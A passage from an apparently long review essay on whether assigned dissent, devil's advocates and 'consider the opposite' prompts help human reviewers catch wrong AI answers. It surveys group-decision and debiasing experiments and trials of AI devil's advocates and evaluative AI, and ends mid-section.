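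### Groups whose members really disagree

Scripts allow a clean comparison, but they leave out the discussion that happens in a real group. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey let 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations argue freely. Each participant first chose an option alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which either all members had chosen the same option or one had chosen differently from the other two. They had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy, which made four conditions with about 17 of the 67 groups in each.

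The study measured what kind of information groups looked for next. Groups tend to seek material that supports the option they already favour, which does little to show whether that option is a bad one. Real disagreement did more to prevent this bias than devil's advocacy did. The researchers identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. Members of a divided group are less sure that they are right, so they have more reason to look at evidence on both sides.

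The same mechanism could help someone who checks AI output if objections lower her confidence mainly when the AI is wrong, but it could hurt her if they lower it equally for every answer.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment...*, used a similar design to study escalation of commitment, which means sticking with a losing course of action or putting even more into it. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some of each kind had a devil's advocate.

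Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This suggests that assigned dissent can add to genuine dissent, even if it is a poor replacement for it. The formal role may have kept the disagreement going over several decisions, when the member in the minority might otherwise have given up. An AI system could similarly combine the two by having a critic argue against an answer only when an independent second model disagrees with that answer.

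Less escalation may not always be better. A losing option may recover, so a group can also err by dropping it too early. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational.

### Whether dissent makes decisions more accurate

A few experiments use tasks with a correct answer, usually a hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds part of the information and the best option becomes clear only when they combine it. In the contracts office, one colleague might know about clause 9, and another might know that the contract is eight months old. A third knows that clause 22 covers contracts in their first year but thinks this one is older. None of them alone has a reason to doubt the thirty-day notice, but together they have enough information to see that it is wrong.

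In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile problem in which they had to choose one of four job candidates. When all three members started with the same wrong preference, the group hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start found the best candidate more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong. They did better still when one member already favoured the best candidate.

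The result for groups in which everyone was wrong is good evidence for Nemeth's claim that mistaken dissent can be useful. Groups improved further when someone was right, which shows that the content of the dissent also matters. Groups whose members disagreed brought up more information, repeated it more often and considered facts that went against their preferences somewhat more fairly.

Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, looked more closely at how disagreement helps and tested whether training could replace it when a group's members all agree. Some groups learned about one of two biases that commonly spoil group decisions, either favouring information that everyone already has or favouring one's first preference, and did an exercise that demonstrated it. Trained groups discussed more information, but their decisions were no better. Among groups without training,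 those whose members disagreed made better decisions.

Disagreement made the discussion more partisan, since members brought up facts that favoured their own choice, but it made each member's private evaluation of the facts less biased. The quality of the decision was related to these private evaluations rather than to the discussion. Klocke also describes earlier research in which people had all the information they needed to find the right answer but kept to their wrong first choice, because they rated facts that supported it as more relevant and credible. If the reviewer has already accepted the answer, she may give clause 22 too little weight even after an AI critic mentions it.

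None of these experiments on accuracy compared a genuine dissenter with a devil's advocate. The closest evidence is an experiment on an "advocacy decision procedure" that Greitemeyer and others published in 2006, which Klocke lists among several attempts that failed to improve decisions on such tasks. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (2017), by Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, states that natural dissent produces high-quality decisions more effectively than contrived dissent, but this is a summary of earlier research, and the paper's own results concern how groups receive dissent.

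Hidden-profile experiments also have a limitation that is important for AI oversight. The researchers choose the information so that members' first preferences will usually be wrong, so a procedure that makes people doubt those preferences can do much good and little harm. In signal-detection terms, the experiments measure something like the hit rate but not false alarms. A reviewer whose AI system is right 95 percent of the time is in nearly the opposite situation, because most of the answers she might doubt are correct.

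### Why assigned dissent has less effect

Researchers have suggested several reasons why assigned dissent has less effect than genuine dissent, and the experiments can test some of these reasons against each other.

The most familiar explanation is that people discount an objection when they know it comes from someone playing a role. This is partly rational, for the same reason that it is partly rational to discount an AI that always objects. But it doesn't easily explain the result for Nemeth's sincere advocate. Her group knew she believed her arguments, and it read the same arguments as the group with a genuine dissenter, so the two groups had almost the same evidence.

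It lacked evidence that she would have spoken up without a request. Someone who volunteers an unpopular opinion is probably surer of it than someone who gives it only when asked. Nemeth similarly says that role-playing does not show the courage and conviction of real dissent. If listeners respond mainly to courage, a model's objections would have little influence, because it risks nothing by making them.

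Nemeth also suggests that people engage differently with a role-player because trying to change that person's mind is pointless. Someone facing a real opponent has to work out why the opponent is unconvinced, which may be why they consider both sides. A model instructed to object will keep objecting whatever the reviewer replies, so the reviewer may not bother to answer.

Surprise may also matter. Klocke points out that people usually expect others to agree with them, and that unexpected disagreement makes them work to explain it. People expect an appointed devil's advocate to object, even if they know the advocate is sincere. This would explain why Nemeth's three advocates had similar results, although she did not measure surprise. It would also mean that people should pay more attention to each objection from an AI critic that rarely objects than from one that objects to everything.

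Weak arguments cannot explain Nemeth's results, because the assigned and genuine dissenters made identical arguments. They may still explain part of the difference between the two kinds of dissent in free discussion, as in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, where devil's advocates had to think of their own objections. People may argue half-heartedly for positions they do not hold. Language models may not have this weakness, but a fluent argument for a false position creates other problems.

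Effort might narrow the gap between assigned and genuine dissent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth praises an investment firm that has its staff spend several days writing a long memo against a purchase they have already decided to make. They then have to defend the memo under questioning. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent", but it is an anecdote with no comparison group. The practice also depends on the writers seriously considering that they are wrong, so it may mostly benefit them. If a model wrote a similar memo in minutes, the reviewer would only read it and might miss that benefit.

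Assigned advocates may also lack persistence. Nemeth says that a dissenter makes others doubt themselves by holding to a position, and someone only doing a job may drop the argument once they feel they have done enough. In her second experiment, however, the advocates and the genuine dissenter followed the same script for all eight rounds, so persistence cannot explain the difference there. It could still matter in ordinary meetings, but a model can repeat an objection as often as its operator likes.

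The explanation with the clearest practical consequence is that genuine dissenters often know something the others don't. De Dreu and Weingart cite research by Hollenbeck and others showing that a team gains more from members whose recommendations are uncorrelated than from members who tend to recommend the same thing. A member who always agrees adds nothing new, which is also why it helps to combine AI models with independent errors. A devil's advocate who has read the same papers as everyone else and shares their view of them can supply counterarguments but not independent judgement.

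This cannot explain Nemeth's results either, because participants received the same information in both conditions. There seem to be at least two separate effects, one from who objects and why, and the other from what the objector knows. An organisation can influence what the objector knows even when it assigns the dissent. Sunstein and Hastie argue that, in theory, a devil's advocate should help a great deal when the role requires her to disclose information that contradicts the group's apparent consensus. They do not strongly endorse appointing one, because the evidence from small groups is mixed. An AI critic could do the equivalent by searching the whole contract, or a database of past disputes, instead of working only from the answer about clause 9.

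### The cost of dissent to the person and the group

Even if genuine dissent works better, organisations may find it hard to encourage, partly because dissent is unpleasant for the people involved. *Physiological Linkage During Group Decision-Making* describes a 2014 study by Jamieson, Valdesolo and Peters, who found that group members whose ideas the others rejected had more vasoconstriction, a narrowing of the blood vessels that suggests a person feels threatened.

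The study concerned rejected ideas in general, and a devil's advocate can at least tell herself that the group is rejecting a role rather than her. But someone who has to object at every meeting and is nearly always overruled may well find it wearing, which is one argument for Janis's advice to rotate the job.

Dissent can harm groups as well. De Dreu and Weingart report that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve decisions, but the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a 2018 meta-analysis by Samba, van Knippenberg and Miller, concludes that when top managers disagree about strategy, their relationships get worse and they exchange and combine information less effectively.

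This finding may differ from that of the hidden-profile experiments, in which disagreement led groups to share more information, because the settings are very different. Participants in an experiment argue about an invented job candidate and then go home. Senior managers may disagree for years, with their budgets and careers at stake, and those who are losing have reasons to keep information to themselves. Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor found that dissent can benefit a group's thinking more in a socially accepting climate, which they suggest groups can create by agreeing on ground rules.

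A reviewer can reject an AI's answer without straining a working relationship. The AI has no career to protect, and it can object to the hundredth contract as readily as to the first. This is probably the strongest practical reason to assign dissent to an AI, and researchers have already tried AI devil's advocates in groups. Some of the social discomfort remains if the AI is presenting a person's views, as in the system that Chappidi and colleagues describe. The others may not know whose objection they are rejecting, but the person who raised it will still see them reject it.

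## Experiments on asking people to consider the opposite

A reviewer can avoid the awkwardness of dissent by arguing against herself. Psychologists have tested this technique since the late 1970s, mostly on people working alone, and it reduces several biases similar to those of a reviewer. But most of the experiments measured bias or confidence, not whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants also usually had to think of the opposing reasons themselves, whereas an AI objector would supply them.

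### Being fair and considering the opposite

*How to overcome bias* (2017), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, describes a well-known experiment in which people with strong views for or against the death penalty read evidence that seemed to support each side. Evidence for either side strengthened the views they already held.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the experiment with two different instructions. One asked people to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The other told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study's quality the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more than the first.

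A parallel experiment was about first impressions. People checking whether a stranger is outgoing tend to ask questions that invite outgoing answers, such as what the stranger likes about parties. Again, getting people to consider the opposite worked better than asking them to be fair. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to consider the opposite both with explicit instructions and with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

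The request to be fair made the researchers' hopes more obvious to participants. If people had only been trying to please the researchers, it should have worked at least as well as asking them to consider the opposite. More likely, they were already willing to be fair but could not see where their judgement was going wrong. So telling the contracts reviewer to check carefully may achieve little. It might be better to ask her whether she would have accepted a single clause as enough support if the model's answer had been that the company could not cancel.

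The death penalty experiment measured whether people held both sides' evidence to the same standard. Doing so is fairer but does not guarantee a correct conclusion, so the experiment could not show whether anyone got closer to the truth.

### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people questions with right answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, and had them estimate the probability that their answer was correct. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier research, they were wrong about 20 percent of the time when they said they were certain.

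In the first experiment, 73 volunteers answered one set of questions normally. For another set, they first wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. Their confidence was much better calibrated when they listed reasons, meaning that it matched their accuracy more closely. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they thought at least 90 percent likely to be right.

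The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons had helped. After choosing an answer, some people wrote one reason supporting it, some wrote one reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Calibration improved significantly only among those who wrote just a reason against their answer. Writing just a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people already had one in mind. Those who wrote one of each improved only slightly, and their reasons against the answer often only qualified their reasons for it. A reviewer who lists pros and cons could easily write cons that only qualify the pros.

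People found it hard to argue against an answer they had just chosen. Of the 66 people assigned to do this, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons supporting their answer, so the researchers excluded them. The improvement remained significant when those 11 were included.

People can become better calibrated without getting better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones (discrimination). In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had a strong reason for the answer they chose, with a correlation of 0.66. The strength of their reasons against it was almost unrelated to their confidence. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to give opposing reasons lowered people's confidence overall, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers to trust most.

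In signal-detection terms, that is closer to a change in criterion (how sure a reviewer must be to accept an answer) than an increase in d' (how well she can tell right answers from wrong ones). If the contracts reviewer becomes ten points less sure of every answer, she will reject more of them, starting with those she already trusted least. A confident wrong answer with a good explanation would still be among the last she rejected.

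Asking people to list what they don't know may be more selective than asking them to consider the opposite. *Known Unknowns* (2015) argues that overconfidence comes partly from neglecting information one does not have. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and it had little effect on confidence in topics where people were not overconfident. This prompt seems well suited to the contracts office, because a reviewer can notice that she has not read the rest of the contract even if she has never heard of clause 22 and so cannot give it as a reason against the answer.

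### How the instruction might work

The usual explanation is that when people consider a suggested answer, they test whether it could be true and mostly recall facts that fit it. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their final judgement. For example, someone asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks may think of Mercedes and BMW, which will raise their estimate.

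Trying harder does not help much if people keep searching in the same one-sided way. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, cite earlier research in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about anchoring reduced the bias. Asking people why the suggested answer might be wrong should work better because it leads them to look for facts they would otherwise overlook.

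In one test of considering the opposite, a researcher took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers at their workplaces. He told some of them he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and told the rest about 5,000, then asked what it was worth. All of them could inspect the car. Before half of them answered, he added that a friend thought the 2,800 figure was too low or the 5,000 figure too high, and asked what argued against the figure he had given.

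Experts who were not asked that question valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high figure and 2,520 after hearing the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Among those who were asked, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap shrank by two-thirds to 347 marks. This is a large effect among experienced professionals, but each group had only 15 people. The friend's opinion also makes the result harder to interpret, because some experts may have been responding to a second person's disagreement rather than to their own reasons.

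A smaller gap does not prove that the valuations became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Considering the opposite moved the low valuations closer to both prices. It moved the high valuations closer to 3,300 but further from 4,500.

In another experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl's re-election, after seeing a supposedly random figure of 20 or 80 percent. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it would not, and some listed none. Listing reasons for the event raised estimates and listing reasons against it lowered them, whichever figure people had seen. The figure still affected estimates about as much as it did when people listed no reasons.

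This suggests that opposing reasons shift the judgement in the other direction without removing the anchor's influence. They could therefore shift a reviewer away from a right answer as well as a wrong one. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgement if people correct for a bias that is not there. The experiment was small, however, and may have missed a modest reduction in anchoring.

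### Any plausible alternative

The alternative does not have to be the exact opposite. Explaining how a hypothetical outcome might come about tends to make it seem more likely, and Hirt and Markman (1995) studied this effect in *Multiple Explanation*. In one experiment with 115 baseball fans, most imagined that the Montreal Expos had won their division and explained why, and some of these fans then did the same for another team. A comparison group explained nothing. All the fans later estimated the Expos' chance of finishing first.

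| What the fans explained | Average estimate of the Expos' chance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A win by the Expos | 69% |
| The Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| The Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| The Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by another plausible team brought the estimates back to about where they would have been without any explanation. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win, had little effect.

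This could make considering alternatives more selective than Koriat's results suggest. When an AI's answer is wrong, at least one alternative is true, so plausible alternatives should be easier to find than when the answer is right. But plausibility depends on what the reviewer knows. A special rule for first-year contracts sounds reasonable whether or not the contract contains one, and a fluent AI could make a far-fetched alternative sound reasonable too.

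Hirt and Markman also found evidence against the simplest version of the memory explanation. Students read about an upcoming football match between two fictional schools, and some explained both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team. Their memory of the facts was still skewed towards that team, compared with that of students who had explained nothing, but their predictions were not.

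Hirt and Markman suggest that explaining a second outcome shows people that the result is less predictable than they had thought, so they start to consider other possibilities. If so, even a mistaken objection might help, as Nemeth argues that mistaken dissenters do. An unfounded worry about clause 12 could lead the reviewer to look through the contract and find clause 22. But Hirt and Markman had created the bias themselves by asking for the first explanation, and they measured success by whether predictions returned to normal, not by whether the predictions were accurate.

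### When reasons are hard to find

Asking for too many reasons can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once one knows what happened. People read about a historical war, learned how it ended and listed either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those who listed ten found it difficult and showed more hindsight bias than those who listed two. They seem to have taken the difficulty of thinking of alternatives as a sign that the actual outcome had been likely.

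In a second experiment, everyone listed five alternatives, but some people furrowed their brows while doing so, which makes a task feel harder. Those people also showed more hindsight bias, which suggests that the feeling of difficulty mattered as well as the alternatives themselves.

It is reasonable to treat difficulty in thinking of counterarguments as evidence for an answer, because reasons against a good answer should usually be harder to find. The car experts thought of 2.7 arguments on average against the high price but only 1.3 against the low one, which was closer to what they thought the car was worth. In the war experiment, people mistakenly drew a conclusion from difficulty that came from the number of reasons the researchers had requested. A review procedure could reduce this risk by asking for one or two reasons and accepting "I can't think of any" as an answer.

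Roese and Vohs (2012) review research on hindsight bias and conclude that considering other causal explanations for an outcome can reduce the bias. Some evidence also suggests that training people to avoid biases can improve their decisions outside the training. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people who had received this kind of training made better decisions in a business case, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence that supported their first idea.

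This training was much more intensive than a line of text in a review form. It used games that warned people about biases, explained in which direction they skew judgements, and provided coaching. The researchers attribute its large effects to personal feedback and repeated practice. Reviewers get little such feedback because they often don't learn whether the answers they accepted were right.

### When someone else supplies the reasons

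If an AI writes the objection, the reviewer doesn't have to search her memory for reasons, so she may not think of further alternatives as Hirt and Markman's participants did. She also doesn't feel how hard the reasons were to find, which should prevent the backfire. But that difficulty is a clue that the answer might be right, and she loses it because a model can write three reasons against a correct answer without apparent effort. On the other hand, the AI can tell her something she couldn't have thought of herself, such as what clause 22 says if she has never read it.

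*Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* reports an experiment that bears on whether people should challenge their own ideas or have someone else do it. People tried to discover hidden rules governing sequences of playing cards. Some were told to try to disprove their own hypotheses, some to think of several hypotheses, and some to do both. Others had a partner assigned to try to disprove their hypotheses.

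People who tried to disprove their own hypotheses made fewer plays merely to confirm them, but they did not discover significantly more rules than people without a strategy. People with a partner did discover significantly more, as did people who followed both instructions. This is encouraging for assigned dissent because the partner was acting on instructions and success meant finding the correct rule. However, the difference between people with a partner and people who argued against themselves may have been due to chance, so the result does not establish that a partner is better.

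In the card task, people could also test a challenge by playing another card. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe a similar approach in science called strong inference, in which researchers think of plausible alternatives and then collect data that can distinguish between them. An AI objection may likewise be most useful when it gives the reviewer something specific to check. For example, she would know where to look after reading "Clause 22 may set a longer period," but not after reading "the contract may contain exceptions."

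Other evidence favours having people think for themselves. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who evaluated hypotheses given to them. Koehler's participants were not responding to objections, however, so the study is only suggestive evidence about counterarguments.

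People may also resist an objection that contradicts what they already think. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Such scrutiny helps a reviewer reject the AI's mistaken objections but also makes her more likely to reject sound ones. The effect may be weaker for her, because she is probably less attached to an answer about notice periods than most people are to their social and political beliefs.

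Requiring reviewers to write their own objections only works if they don't have AI write them. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had 36 master's students write counterarguments to AI-generated arguments without using AI. One student submitted a largely AI-written text and later admitted it. Two AI-text detectors gave such different results that the researchers relied on an experienced teacher's judgement instead. They concluded that the students' counterarguments were logical, but without a comparison group they could not show that writing them had improved anyone's thinking.

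### A chatbot designed to reduce bias

The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a randomised trial that compared direct AI advice with questions meant to make people think. The team analysed responses from 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no chatbot, and another could consult one if they wished. A third had to send the chatbot a message before answering each question, and it could give them direct advice. A fourth also had to send a message, but the chatbot was instructed to ask questions and not give answers. One question suggested in the instructions was what the problem would look like from the opposite perspective.

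The direct advice reduced three of the four biases tested:

- **Sunk costs.** People chose between a hotel meeting room they had already booked and a better, free room in a library. Having paid the full $300 and not just a $30 deposit made people without the chatbot 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel. With direct advice, the difference was 16 points.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the route that is less often late, but the passenger misses a flight. Without the chatbot, this bad outcome made people 32 points more likely to choose the worse route next time. Direct advice reduced this to 10 points.
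- **Anchoring.** People estimated the number of babies born each day in the United States after seeing a random figure of 100 or 50,000. The higher figure raised the median estimate by about 24,000 without the chatbot and by about 2,000 with direct advice.

The reflective questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, but the results do not rule out a modest benefit. For sunk costs, the estimates are compatible with effects from a 14-point reduction to a 3-point increase. The questions did make people's answers more consistent, though not necessarily better, across two versions of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five.

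The direct advice may have worked simply because it gave people the answer. A chatbot that supplies the American birth rate can correct a user's estimate without improving the user's reasoning. When people later worked without the chatbot on new problems involving two of the biases, the groups did not differ significantly.

The remaining test used a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar, better one look more attractive. Direct advice increased the decoy's effect by about 20 percentage points. In the team's own testing, the chatbot correctly explained that the decoy was there to push people towards the expensive magazine subscription, but then recommended that subscription as the most logical choice. People thus seem to have followed the advice whether it was good or incoherent, which is the problem AI objections are supposed to solve.

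Many participants also dropped out. In the group without a chatbot, 94 percent finished, compared with 70 percent of those who had to seek direct advice and 65 percent of those who got reflective questions. Those who left differed from those who stayed, and the team calculates that under worst-case assumptions some effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Reviewers at work cannot drop out of a task so easily, but they could send the chatbot a token message and carry on as before.

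## Experiments with AI objections to AI advice

Only a few experiments have given people AI advice together with AI-written arguments against it. Some found that people accepted less of the wrong advice. But the largest improvement came from a design that also stopped marking one answer as the AI's choice, and that change may explain most of the improvement.

### A devil's advocate in the group chat

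In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups of three predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a short profile of a real defendant and made a prediction alone. The group then saw a prediction from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and voted. In most groups, a devil's advocate powered by GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, joined the chat. It had a red skull icon, and participants knew its role.

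The researchers built four versions. Two opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed whatever most of the group had first predicted. In each pair, one version only posted three short critiques at the start. The other took part in the discussion and challenged each reason someone gave for the prediction it had to oppose.

The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, 24 of which had no devil's advocate. Only the interactive version that opposed RiskComp detectably raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points, or one more correct decision in fifteen. The p-value was 0.047, so if the advocate had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 5 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues compared four versions with the control groups on three measures, so one such result among the twelve comparisons could easily be luck.

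An AI objector is mainly meant to keep people from accepting wrong advice, but no version detectably reduced the groups' acceptance of it. The version that only posted critiques of RiskComp may have made groups slightly more willing to accept RiskComp's correct predictions (p = 0.062). This result may be noise, or weak critiques may have reassured people, much as Nemeth's devil's advocates led people to think up more support for their original views.

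RiskComp often gave wrong advice, which makes the experiment an easy test for an objector. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training data. In the group task, its advice was correct for 37.5 percent of those defendants and 62.5 percent of the others, or about 56 percent overall. An advocate that always opposed RiskComp therefore argued for the correct answer about 44 percent of the time, far more often than it would with a reliable AI.

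The interactive advocate improved accuracy mainly for the kinds of defendants included in RiskComp's training data. This suggests that it did not help simply by making groups distrust RiskComp. Distrust should have raised accuracy most for the kind of defendant missing from the training data, because a group that rejected every prediction about those defendants would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. However, each group judged only two of them, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect there.

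Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate did poorly on these cases because they had given it RiskComp's prediction but no information about the training data. In one group, the advocate did ask whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was the right question, but it couldn't be answered from the defendant's profile. The advocate also tended to repeat itself and ask about facts nobody had, and some participants began to ignore or make fun of it.

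Participants whose interactive advocate argued against RiskComp were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest. Compared with the control groups, they also found their teammates' contributions less precise and less useful. Their discussions were about 200 words longer, and the researchers suspect that constant argument made the experience unpleasant. A company that chooses its review procedure by asking staff how well it works might therefore reject one that improves accuracy.

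### Groups with senior and junior members

People can also like an AI objector that does not change their decisions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied this in South Korea with 48 people in groups of four. In each group, three people played senior staff who decided whether the fourth, a junior, deserved a bonus. The groups chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions they received led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one.

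Each group did one task without AI and one with a GPT-4o devil's advocate that posted a counterargument about every eight messages. Members were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when they had the AI. Psychological safety (how safe people feel to disagree) did not change significantly. One senior found the AI useful at first but increasingly ignored it.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. It gives the same average and spread as the earlier paper for how safe juniors felt with the AI's counterarguments, so the earlier 48 people are probably half of these 96. The two experiments should not count as independent results.

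The new half tested the arrangement that Chappidi and colleagues describe, in which an AI passes on a person's dissent as its own. Juniors could send their objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them among its own counterarguments. The seniors did not know about this. The researchers expected it to protect the juniors, but it made them feel worse:

| Juniors' average rating (1 to 7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's objections |
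|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Interviews suggest why. Juniors had hoped that the AI would get their views a hearing, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The juniors' dissent was genuine, but it looked assigned to the seniors because it came through the AI, and this seems to have made it less persuasive. Juniors also had more work to do, because they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn. The averages are rough because each half of the experiment had only 12 juniors.

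Neither paper can show whether the AI improved decisions, because the tasks had no correct answers. In the larger experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but left most outcomes unchanged. They may be worth having in a group with a timid junior member, but they would not help the contracts office catch a wrong answer about clause 9.

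### Evaluative AI

In the other experiments, people worked alone. The most promising result comes from evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023 as an alternative to recommending one answer and explaining it. In the contracts office, it might show the reviewer clauses 9 and 22 together, with the evidence for and against two readings, one in which thirty days' notice is enough and one in which the company must give more. It would not recommend either reading.

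Miller worries that people fix on recommendations and then accept or dismiss them without much thought. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have built only a handful of evaluative systems. They propose a method in which each option and each piece of evidence starts with a weight between 0 and 1. Evidence for an option raises its score, evidence against it lowers the score, and the system ranks the options by score. A user who disagrees can change a weight and see whether the ranking changes.

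In Yin and colleagues' medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a bronchodilator, which opens the airways, scores 0.31. They regard the ranking as the system's preference and leave the decision to the user. But a busy reviewer could easily treat the top-ranked option as a recommendation, which would bring back the problem that evaluative AI is supposed to avoid. Yin and colleagues have not tested the proposal on users.

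In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a form of evaluative AI with 450 people in Germany. EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain why it is illegal. Participants looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, on a mock social network and chose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. For example, a post calling refugees an infestation broke the law against incitement to hatred.

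A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one provision highlighted as the AI's suggestion, with a short reason. The rest used evaluative AI, which gave arguments for and against several provisions and highlighted none. In both AI groups, the AI favoured the right provision for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other. When the evaluative AI was wrong, it gave the strongest supporting arguments for the wrong provision and played down the alternatives.

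| Share choosing the correct provision | One highlighted provision | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It was greatest when the AI favoured a provision close to the right one, such as incitement to crime in place of incitement to hatred. When the AI favoured an irrelevant law, such as one on data forgery, people with the highlighted suggestion mostly noticed the error themselves. The paper describes some advantage for evaluative AI even then, but its statistical model implies almost none. This pattern is encouraging because reviewers most need help with plausible errors.

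Evaluative AI had less effect on the rest of the report. Independent raters did not find that people who used it wrote better reasons than the other two groups. When the AI favoured too broad a provision, 92 percent of evaluative users chose a severe penalty such as removing the post, compared with 81 percent of those who saw a highlighted suggestion. That difference may be due to chance, but there was no sign that weighing arguments made people more restrained. Evaluative users also took longer. When the AI was right, their median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those who saw a highlighted suggestion.

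The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the study cannot show whether evaluative AI makes people more likely to judge legal posts illegal.

### How often the AI must be wrong

Half of the AI's suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which would be a terrible record for a real product. Whether evaluative AI is worth using depends on how often the AI errs, because it gained 28 points when the AI was wrong but lost 4.7 when the AI was right. If e is the AI's error rate, the two versions give the same overall accuracy when the gain and the loss cancel out:

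28.0 × e = 4.7 × (1 − e)

e = 4.7 / 32.7 ≈ 0.14

Evaluative AI therefore produces more correct reports if the AI is wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. If the AI is wrong less often, the highlighted suggestion does better:

| AI error rate | Accuracy with one highlighted provision | Accuracy with evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 82% |
| 14% | 81% | 81% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 50% | 66% | 78% |

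The 14 percent figure is very uncertain. The 4.7-point loss was not statistically significant, so evaluative AI may not reduce accuracy when the AI is right, in which case it would be better at any error rate. But Sekwenz and colleagues also tested whether the two versions were equally accurate to within five points, and could not establish that they were. With 150 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 13-point loss to a gain of 3 or 4 points. Even if the 28-point gain were exact, the break-even rate could then be as high as 31 or 32 percent.

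The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If acting on a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, the break-even rate would fall to about 3 percent, and evaluative AI would be worth using even with a fairly reliable model.

People's behaviour may also change with the AI's error rate. Someone who has used an AI for months and found it nearly always right will probably accept its suggestions more readily than a participant who is new to it. The highlighted suggestion might then do more harm each time it is wrong. Evaluative AI might also work less well if experienced users learn to pick whichever option has the longest list of points for it.

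### The arguments or the missing recommendation

Compared with the highlighted suggestion, Evaluative AI added arguments for and against the options and removed the AI's recommendation. Either change could have produced the 28-point gain.

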